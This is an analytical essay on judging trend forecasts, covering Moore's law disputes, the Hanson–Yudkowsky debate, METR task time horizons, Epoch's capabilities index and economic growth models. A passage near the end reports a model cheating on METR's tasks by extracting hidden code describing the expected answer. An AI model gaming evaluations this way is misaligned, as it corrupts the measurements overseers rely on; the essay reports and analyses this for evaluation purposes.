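Popper also argued, more ambitiously, that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on new knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This rules out detailed forecasts of inventions but does not obviously rule out forecasts of totals. An insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. Similarly, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 how many components would fit on a chip. Ten years later he credited 20-fold growth to larger chips, 32-fold to finer features and a further 100-fold to "circuit and device cleverness", most of which he could not have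 described when he made the forecast.

### How a claim survives a failure

Changing the measure is the easiest way to protect a trend claim, and it works best when the original measure was vague. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The prediction has a date and a number but no unit, so in 2045 its supporters could choose whichever test of intelligence best supported it.

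Changing the start date can have a similar effect. The price of memory chips, adjusted for quality, fell by about 41 per cent a year from 1974 to 1979 but only about 19 per cent a year from 1986 to 1996. An analyst can also move individual data points. Tuomi shows in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that a 16-kilobit memory chip could represent 1976, when it was available, or 1983, when shipments suggest it was cheapest to make. If capacity doubles every two years, that choice changes the apparent level of technology elevenfold.

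Defenders of a trend law can also say that a new technology will continue the trend when the old one stalls. Kurzweil claimed in 2000 that at least twenty technologies were waiting to replace the silicon chip, though nobody could necessarily say which would succeed, so the failure of any one of them would not count against him. With milestone lists, the compiler can add or regroup events until the gaps between them fit the trend, as Modis's changing lists show.

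Supporters can also call a missed forecast a delay. But if the measure doubles every year, even a three-year delay means the forecast was too high by a factor of eight.

These changes are sometimes justified. The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging a revised theory by whether it correctly predicts something new or only accommodates the old version's failure. By that standard, Moore revised his law well in 1975, when he changed the expected doubling time from one year to two, a new prediction that could be tested.

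### Tuomi and Kurzweil on Moore's law

Tuomi, a Finnish innovation researcher, argued in 2002 that Moore's law had never been valid, and that people had made it seem valid by changing its meaning and choosing favourable data. The table compares the main versions of the law with the evidence he collected.

| Version | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component double every year, to 65,000 in 1975 | The chip Moore cited in 1975 held 16,384 bits |
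| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips double every two years | Intel processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000 |
| Popular version | Transistors double every 18 months | This would have given about 1.5 billion transistors in 2000 |
| Processing power | Instructions per second double every 18 months | Intel processors took about three years |
| Price | The cost of computing halves every 18 months | Estimates vary widely by period and method |

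Moore reached his forecast of 65,000 components by starting with one transistor in 1959 and doubling it 16 times. The chip he cited in 1975 was a memory device about to go on sale, which Intel soon withdrew. He plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. The forecast was therefore one or two doublings too high, depending on what counts as a component. Moore had also switched from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. In 1979 he described his curve as a limit and showed most of Intel's recent chips 10 to 1,000 times below it, so an ordinary chip could no longer count as evidence against the law.

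Moore denied ever saying that the doubling time was 18 months, and attributed the figure to a colleague who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. Intel nevertheless credited him with it on its website in April 2002. The company later removed all specific doubling times from the page, so the page no longer gave a version of the law that could be tested.

Tuomi is right about the 18-month version but too harsh on the two-year one. His own figures for Intel's first processor and the Pentium 4 imply that transistor counts doubled every 24.5 months on average over 29 years. The pace was uneven, though. Tuomi finds doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor and 54 months across the early Pentium families. Counts then jumped when Intel put memory on the same chip as the processor. In 1998, for example, added memory took the Celeron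 chip from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million in a new version within months.

Tuomi also made an arithmetic mistake that weakens his case on prices. He reports that quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 41 per cent a year in the late 1990s, and says that they therefore halved every 24 months. But a price falling at that rate halves in 16 months; 24 months is how long a price rising by 41 per cent a year takes to double.

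| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time given by Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

By one estimate, computer prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the 18-month rule implies, but by another they fell much more slowly. Both estimates adjust for quality, but they value improvements in computers differently.

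Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* reports that the organisers of a Stanford conference had scheduled Kurzweil to debate Tuomi in 2003. Kurzweil was defending a broader claim than Moore's law. He had written in 2001 that his observations did not depend on Moore's law continuing, and he was already measuring speed per dollar then, so he did not change the measure to escape Tuomi's criticism. His broader claim can also be proved wrong, because speed per dollar will stop rising if chips stop improving and nothing replaces them.

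Kurzweil was less careful with rates. *The Singularity Is Near* gives a doubling time of 2.0 years for transistors on Intel processors, close to the average from Tuomi's figures, but a halving time of 1.1 years for the cost of one transistor cycle and a doubling time of 2.7 years for clock speed. In an article, Kurzweil (2006) says that under Moore's law, information technologies double in power every year. He also counts 24 doublings of speed per dollar since he arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about forty years earlier, or one every 20 months. He believes the rate has risen over time, so the average does not refute him, but it does not support a constant one-year law either.

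The two men also disagreed about whether hardware was the right thing to measure. Tuomi quotes the complaint that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, and Moore found that some tasks took longer on his newer computer. Kurzweil answers a similar complaint in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He says that users keep demanding more functions, and that delays would soon vanish if they stopped.

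The economist Arnold Kling concluded from Tuomi's article that the true doubling time was perhaps closer to three years, and that the difference mattered greatly for Kurzweil's long-range predictions. Between 2002 and 2045, computing power would grow by a factor of about 430 million if it doubled every 18 months, but only about 21,000 if it doubled every three years.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested concepts

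Even when people agree on a measure, several laws can fit the same history. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued about this on a blog in December 2008 while debating whether machine intelligence would cause a sudden jump in growth.

Hanson advised trusting a concept in an unfamiliar situation only if it has worked in familiar ones. He preferred concepts from fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had checked them against data and against one another. He later explained in *Vet Abstractions* how anyone can vet concepts, for example by collecting examples and testing which abstract claims apply to them. He says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is the lack of such vetting.

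Yudkowsky replied that we often cannot learn from familiar cases which concept to apply to unfamiliar ones. Moore's law might describe progress per calendar year, the return on rapidly growing investment, or progress per year of researchers' thinking. We cannot easily separate these readings using the history of computing, because investment rose steadily and researchers' brains never got faster. But suppose researchers ran on the latest chips. If the law describes progress per calendar year, chips still double in speed every two years. If it describes progress per year of thinking, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, and the number of doublings reaches infinity after four years.

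Hanson pointed to his own economic model of machine workers, which assumes, as standard growth models do, that productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the model added all labour together, so having a hundred times as many researchers had the same effect as having researchers who thought a hundred times faster. Software managers know that adding people to a project does not shorten it proportionally. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed and number differently.

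Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions a model may contain before it no longer counts as vetted. Without a stated rule, critics can demand vetting only for models whose conclusions they dislike. Hanson answered that vetting is a matter of degree and should affect how confident people are in a model. His answer is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but it also applies to his own forecasts, since nobody has tested standard growth models on an economy of thinking machines.

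At least part of Yudkowsky's argument can be tested, even without a close precedent. For instance, researchers could check whether chip designers finish sooner with much faster design software, and by how much.

### What defenders can say

An imprecise law can still forecast better than its rivals. In 1965, a straight-line forecast that added about ten components a year would have predicted roughly 170 for 1975. The actual figure was at least 16,000. Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two to four, while the straight line was too low by a factor of about 100 or more. Tuomi correctly calls Moore's forecast wrong, but it would have been a far better guide for anyone planning a computer company.

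Defenders can also give probabilities, which researchers can score even though no single outcome refutes them. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the answer to seven turns out to be yes. A forecaster who gave each yes a 70 per cent chance scores 0.21, one who always said 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who always said 95 per cent scores 0.27. The method penalises both vagueness and overconfidence, but it needs many forecasts that do not all depend on the same events, and a law of world history provides very few.

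Sceptics can make claims that are just as hard to prove wrong. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) asks whether exponential trends have any predictive value or merely connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. But he also claims that fundamental intellectual achievement is not inexorably speeding up, and such achievement is no easier to measure than Kurzweil's pace of change.

Tuomi predicted in 2002 that the chip industry's self-driven growth was about to end, but did not say when or by what measure. Apple's M1 chip of 2020 has 16 billion transistors, which implies a doubling time of 28 months since the Pentium 4. Tuomi could cite this figure as evidence that growth had slowed, while his opponents could cite it as evidence that growth had continued. Unlike the Pentium 4, the M1 also includes a graphics processor, so the two transistor counts are not directly comparable.

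### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has published many dated predictions, so his forecasts are easier to check than most. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent.

Other judges were much less generous. Forbes called the predictions for 2009 mostly inaccurate, citing one that people would create most text by speaking to computers. Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the paper on S-curve fitting, divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. In the results he published in 2013, they rated a little over 40 per cent true or weakly true. He repeated the exercise for the book's predictions for 2019, and about a quarter received those grades.

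Some of the gap comes from how the judges treated predictions that came true late or in an altered form. Kurzweil rated predictions that came true a year or two late as "essentially correct". He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The fastest machine that year on TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by a standard speed test, reached less than a tenth of this speed, and the first to exceed it appeared in 2013. Kurzweil defended his prediction by counting Google's entire network of computers as one supercomputer.

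Even the 86 per cent would be weak support for the law of accelerating returns. Many of the predictions concern particular products and habits, which a well-informed engineer might have foreseen without a general law. A better test would have been to ask other technologists in the 1990s to forecast the same things and compare the results.

### A checklist for a testable trend claim

A forecaster can prevent most of these disputes by stating six things in advance. The table applies them to Moore's 1965 forecast and to Kurzweil's 2001 claim that accelerating progress appears across many technologies and time scales, however one examines the data.

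| Item | Kurzweil, 2001 | Moore, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The pace of technological change, with no unit | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component |
| Data source | Many technologies, none decisive | Integrated circuits, with no named dataset |
| Curve | "At least" exponential | Doubling every year |
| Error band | None | None |
| Date | None | 1975 |
| Rival forecast | None | None |

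Kurzweil's claim could be proved wrong if he narrowed it. For example, he could have predicted that calculations per second per dollar, on a named benchmark and after inflation, would double every 18 months from 2001 to 2011. That would be a hundredfold increase, compared with tenfold under the three-year doubling time that Kling suggested. The two forecasts would not overlap even if each allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction.

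Moore's forecast needs fewer changes to be testable. If he had allowed an error of a factor of four either way, the range would have been about 16,000 to 262,000 components. A 16-kilobit memory chip would have been at the lower edge if each bit counted as one component, and well inside the range if the transistor and the capacitor that store a bit counted separately. So he would also have had to define a component before 1975.

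## Trend lines for AI capability

Forecasts of AI progress can meet more of that checklist than most trend laws, because two research groups each publish a defined measure of capability and the data behind it. METR reports the length of task each model can complete (its time horizon), and Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of tests into a single number. Both measures have risen fast, but forecasts based on them differ widely depending on which years are fitted. The newest models are also close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

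### From task times to a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the professionals start without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

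METR then has an AI model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a March review of the method, METR (2026) sets out the formula, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and h is its time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The constant β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR puts h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and β is roughly 0.6. The curve therefore gives the model a 98 per cent chance on a one-minute task, 82 per cent on a one-hour task and 37 per cent on a 30-hour task. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

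METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take humans, not how long a model can work alone. AI models usually finish the tasks several times faster than humans do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. One of the researchers who developed the measure warns that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

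### From many benchmarks to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to join many of them into one long scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

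score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If the slope α is 2, a benchmark of difficulty 2 separates them well, with scores of 31 and 79 per cent. They would score 96 and nearly 100 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 0, and only 1 and 6 per cent on one of difficulty 4. A computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

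The numbers on the scale are partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's 20-point lead does not make it 15 per cent more capable. Adding benchmarks can also shift the estimates for older models, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more would feed into the index.

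### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues say they used a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully capture a model's abilities. The number predicts benchmark results fairly well. The predictions account for an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed a different set of language models and found that one underlying component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation across standard benchmarks.

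These percentages have the same weakness as the 77 per cent that Turchin and colleagues found for ancient societies. Newer models tend to have more data, more computing power and better training, so their scores on almost all tests will rise together even if the tests require unrelated skills. Comparing models of similar overall capability is a better check, and it shows that they have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, several Claude models score higher than the index predicts. On GeoBench, which uses images, Claude models tend to do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models tend to do better.

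The index also tracks METR's measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60 per cent of the models, then tested it on the others. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. With the horizon in minutes, the formula is

horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

Each additional unit on the capability index multiplies the time horizon by 40, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

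A single time horizon is reasonable for comparing general-purpose models and looking for changes in the pace of progress, but it is less useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### How the starting date changes the trend

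In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time (METR 2026). The last two columns of the table below show each new rate extended for a year from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 44 hours |
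| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours |

By February 2027, models would reach tasks of about one working week at the slowest rate and about five at the fastest. A year later, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 22, although both come from the same table and assume exponential growth.

Neither window is clearly right. The longer one gives weight to models from 2019 and 2020 that could complete only tasks lasting seconds, and whose methods may be a poor guide to current ones. The shorter one reflects recent methods but contains few models. When a rate is estimated from a short record, forecast errors grow the further it is extended, as Farmer and Lafond showed for technology costs.

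The new tasks also steepened the trend after 2023, even though the models were the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR considers the new task set better but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity, because METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's index also shows faster progress in recent years. Epoch AI looked for a date at which growth in the best score changed, and found that it sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The same kind of analysis of METR's data shows a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024.

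The size of the acceleration depends on uncertain early scores. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scores 109 on the index, with an interval from 89 to 116. The best score rose by about 8 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, but by only about 4 points a year if measured from GPT-3.5, which was released three months after GLaM and scores 119. From April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose by about 17 points a year. These rates use only the end points, whereas Epoch fitted all the leading models, but they show why Epoch advises caution about estimates from before 2023. That there was an acceleration is harder to doubt, because it appears from either starting point.

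The method also allows for just one sudden change. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual, in which case detecting it would require other methods.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict later data. Epoch AI fitted each curve to an early part of the record, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It tested the curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

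For three of the four, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Companies train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, which resembles the shift to faster growth in Hanson's sequence of growth modes.

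Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two-line model, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for the form the speed-up took. Nobody could have fitted the line for reasoning models before such models existed, and the two-line model can't predict when the next change of this kind will happen.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration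 than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

Time horizons grow much more slowly when models can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning) tests models on 43 benchmarks where they must answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the horizon lengths are not directly comparable, but the gap in growth rates suggests that written reasoning and longer work on each problem account for much of the recent speed-up.

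### Rival curves on the same data

In March 2025, METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

Ge and colleagues replied with the S-curve whose inflection point falls in June 2025. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes in June, and because the inflection point is at half the ceiling, the ceiling is a little over three hours.

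Newer models passed that level within months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than three times the ceiling, and even the lowest alternative estimate in its March review is just over five hours. Yet this S-curve had the smallest error of the five curves that Ge and colleagues compared. Its mean squared error, measured on the horizons themselves, was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They cautioned that the comparison was unfair because the curves had been fitted in different ways.

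They also proposed a model with two S-curves that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning).

"Base" is the capability a model has without written reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. They proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially while some of the curves are still rising, then levels off after the last one. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, exponential growth continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time, as Kurzweil's succession of S-curves also requires.

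The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, and both now look too low. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and described it as on trend. If the time horizon doubled every 196 days from there, it would reach about six hours by early July 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached twice that by February. This is evidence against the constants in both forecasts, but not against S-curves in general, because one with a higher ceiling would also fit the Opus 4.6 result.

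METR's results up to December 2025 do not show which curve the trend follows either. A reanalysis of its individual task results compared steady exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fit almost equally well, with Brier scores of about 0.067, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Where the measurement runs out

METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five. No task is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of how much further it could go, so the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

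Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also included a mistaken penalty that made every success curve slightly too flat. This exaggerated strong models' success on very long tasks, and removing the penalty lowered their horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut at the end of a two-year series would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days, so the mistake affected the estimated horizons much more than the trend.

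Other reasonable choices move the estimate for Opus 4.6 further.

| Calculation | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is an experiment with altered data, in which a better record on easy tasks perversely lowers the horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and raise the horizon. The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on several public tasks that involve optimising code for AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

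METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the human testers a very small and biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and has found that AI does worse on messier ones. These are good reasons not to equate a 12-hour horizon with 12 hours of an employee's work.

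Errors in METR's estimates of task length affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, all the horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the estimates are accurate for short tasks, but the longest tasks really take half as long as METR believes. The rise from GPT-4's roughly four minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours would then be nearly seven doublings instead of nearly eight, and the doubling time would be about 15 per cent longer.

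Cheating has become a bigger problem than any of these. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

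The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. Projecting from Opus 4.6 to late June gives about 36 hours with an 89-day doubling time, about 20 with a 196-day doubling time, and 12 with no progress. All three fall within the standard result's interval of 5 to 40 hours, so that result cannot settle the trend either.

METR has since turned to other evidence. According to the non-profit Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment of 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark analysis used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and included unreleased models, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Globaia also reports that METR said the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

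### Readings that would separate the curves

The next table extends five curves from 12 hours in February 2026. The logistic curve has its inflection point on that date, and its doubling time long before then is 89 days. The hyperbola's first doubling also takes 89 days, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Curve | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
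| Logistic | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| Exponential, 196 days | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| Exponential, 131 days | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| Exponential, 89 days | 206 hours | 3,534 hours |
| Hyperbola | 387 hours | 960,000 hours |

A reliable measurement in early 2027, even one off by a factor of two either way, could distinguish the logistic from the fastest exponential, but not that exponential from the hyperbola. By 2028 the exponential and the hyperbola differ by a factor of more than 200, and the hyperbola becomes infinite that July. The hyperbola's horizon of 960,000 hours is about 480 years of full-time work, so the curve would have to fail well before reaching it or refer to something no one could test on people.

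METR can't get any of these readings with its current tasks. To distinguish 44 hours from 206, it would need many tasks that take people 50 to 300 hours, with measured times for a large share of them. It would also have to settle on the tasks, the fitting method and the treatment of cheating before the results came in. Otherwise a change in the measurement could look like a change in the trend, as partly happened when the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days.

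A slowdown should appear in the growth rate before it appears in the total. World population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve for about twenty years after its growth rate began to fall, and AI time horizons could similarly keep reaching new highs while each doubling took longer. Several consecutive doublings, each slower than the last, would be better evidence for an S-curve than one disappointing model.

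Epoch's scale can already cover a wider range of ability, and Ho and colleagues used it to make a forecast that nobody can check yet. They found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which by their formula doubles the time horizon every four to five months. Extending this trend to October 2028 gives a score of about 4.4 and, by their estimate, a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast needs a definition of a week, because the formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

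### How earlier forecasts did

METR's original trend, from March 2025, is old enough to check. It showed horizons doubling about every seven months, and the latest leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of roughly one hour. Extending that trend gives about 3.3 hours for early 2026. The standard estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours and the lowest alternative is about five, so the forecast was too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 3.6. METR had noted that progress might have accelerated in 2024, and the faster rate from that shorter window predicted later horizons better, although only a handful of models supported it at the time.

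In late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. It revised the estimate in 2026 after newer models exceeded the trend. A revised trend may describe the data well, but it doesn't make the earlier forecast accurate.

Human forecasters also underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, whereas answering 50 per cent would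 have scored 0.25. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models eventually reached on three language and mathematics benchmarks. All four questions depended on the same general progress, so the results are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

Forecasts of very fast progress have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The project graded its own predictions for 2025, as Kurzweil did his, but it reported a shortfall, with measurable quantities advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, developments the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three.

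## Steady economic growth since 1820 and the case for an AI-driven acceleration

Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even as railways, electricity, antibiotics and computers arrived. This is hard to reconcile with any law of ever-faster progress. The table uses Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars, which start at $1,257 per person in 1820.

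| Period | Output per person at the end | Growth per year, per person | Growth per year, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | $2,445 | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 1870–1913 | $5,301 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 1913–1950 | $9,561 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 1950–1973 | $16,689 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 1973–2008 | $31,178 | 1.8% | 2.9% |

The American economy became about 750 times larger over the period, but its growth rate fell. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen nearly 40-fold. His equation describes the whole world, where growth did speed up for much of the twentieth century, but part of that increase came from poorer countries adopting existing technology. The United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period, so its record is a better guide to how fast new technology raises output.

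Growth would have to accelerate from this steady rate for Roodman's median date of 2047 or Hanson's next growth mode to prove correct. Many economists consider AI the most plausible cause of such an acceleration, because it might do research as well as production.

### Jones's idea equation

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that can produce both steady and accelerating growth. In slightly simplified form it is

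dA/dt = L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology and L is research effort. The constant λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = L^λ / A^β.

If L is constant and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. Growth stays constant only if L^λ and A^β rise at the same percentage rate. With research effort growing at a rate n, that means λ·n = β·g, so

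g = (λ/β)·n.

If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort has to grow by 4.5 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1.5 per cent.

Kremer's simplest model is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. Jones showed that modern data contradict it. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but productivity growth did not rise fivefold.

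The demographic transition ended the feedback in which better technology raised population and therefore L. Research effort kept growing for other reasons, including longer schooling, a larger share of workers in research, and new countries entering science. But these changes did not automatically speed up as technology improved, so they produced steady growth instead of acceleration.

In a 2002 paper, Jones attributed about 80 per cent of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and research intensity, neither of which can rise indefinitely. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 per cent, and if world population also levels off, growth in income per person eventually falls to zero in his model. Steady growth since 1820 may therefore be as temporary as the hyperbolic growth of population was.

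### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much harder research has become. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers, then divided the growth rate of technology by that number to get research productivity.

| | Density of computer chips | US economy |
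|---|---|---|
| Period | 1971–2014 | 1930s to 2000s |
| Rise in research effort | 18-fold | 23-fold |
| Fall in research productivity | 18-fold | 41-fold |
| Yearly fall in research productivity | About 7% | About 5% |
| β, if λ is 1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain that pace.

Research productivity fell at similar rates in the two cases, but β differs greatly because chips improved so much faster. To keep the growth rate constant, the chip industry (β = 0.2) needs about 15 per cent more researchers each time chip density doubles, while the economy (β = 3.1) needs nearly nine times as many each time its productivity doubles.

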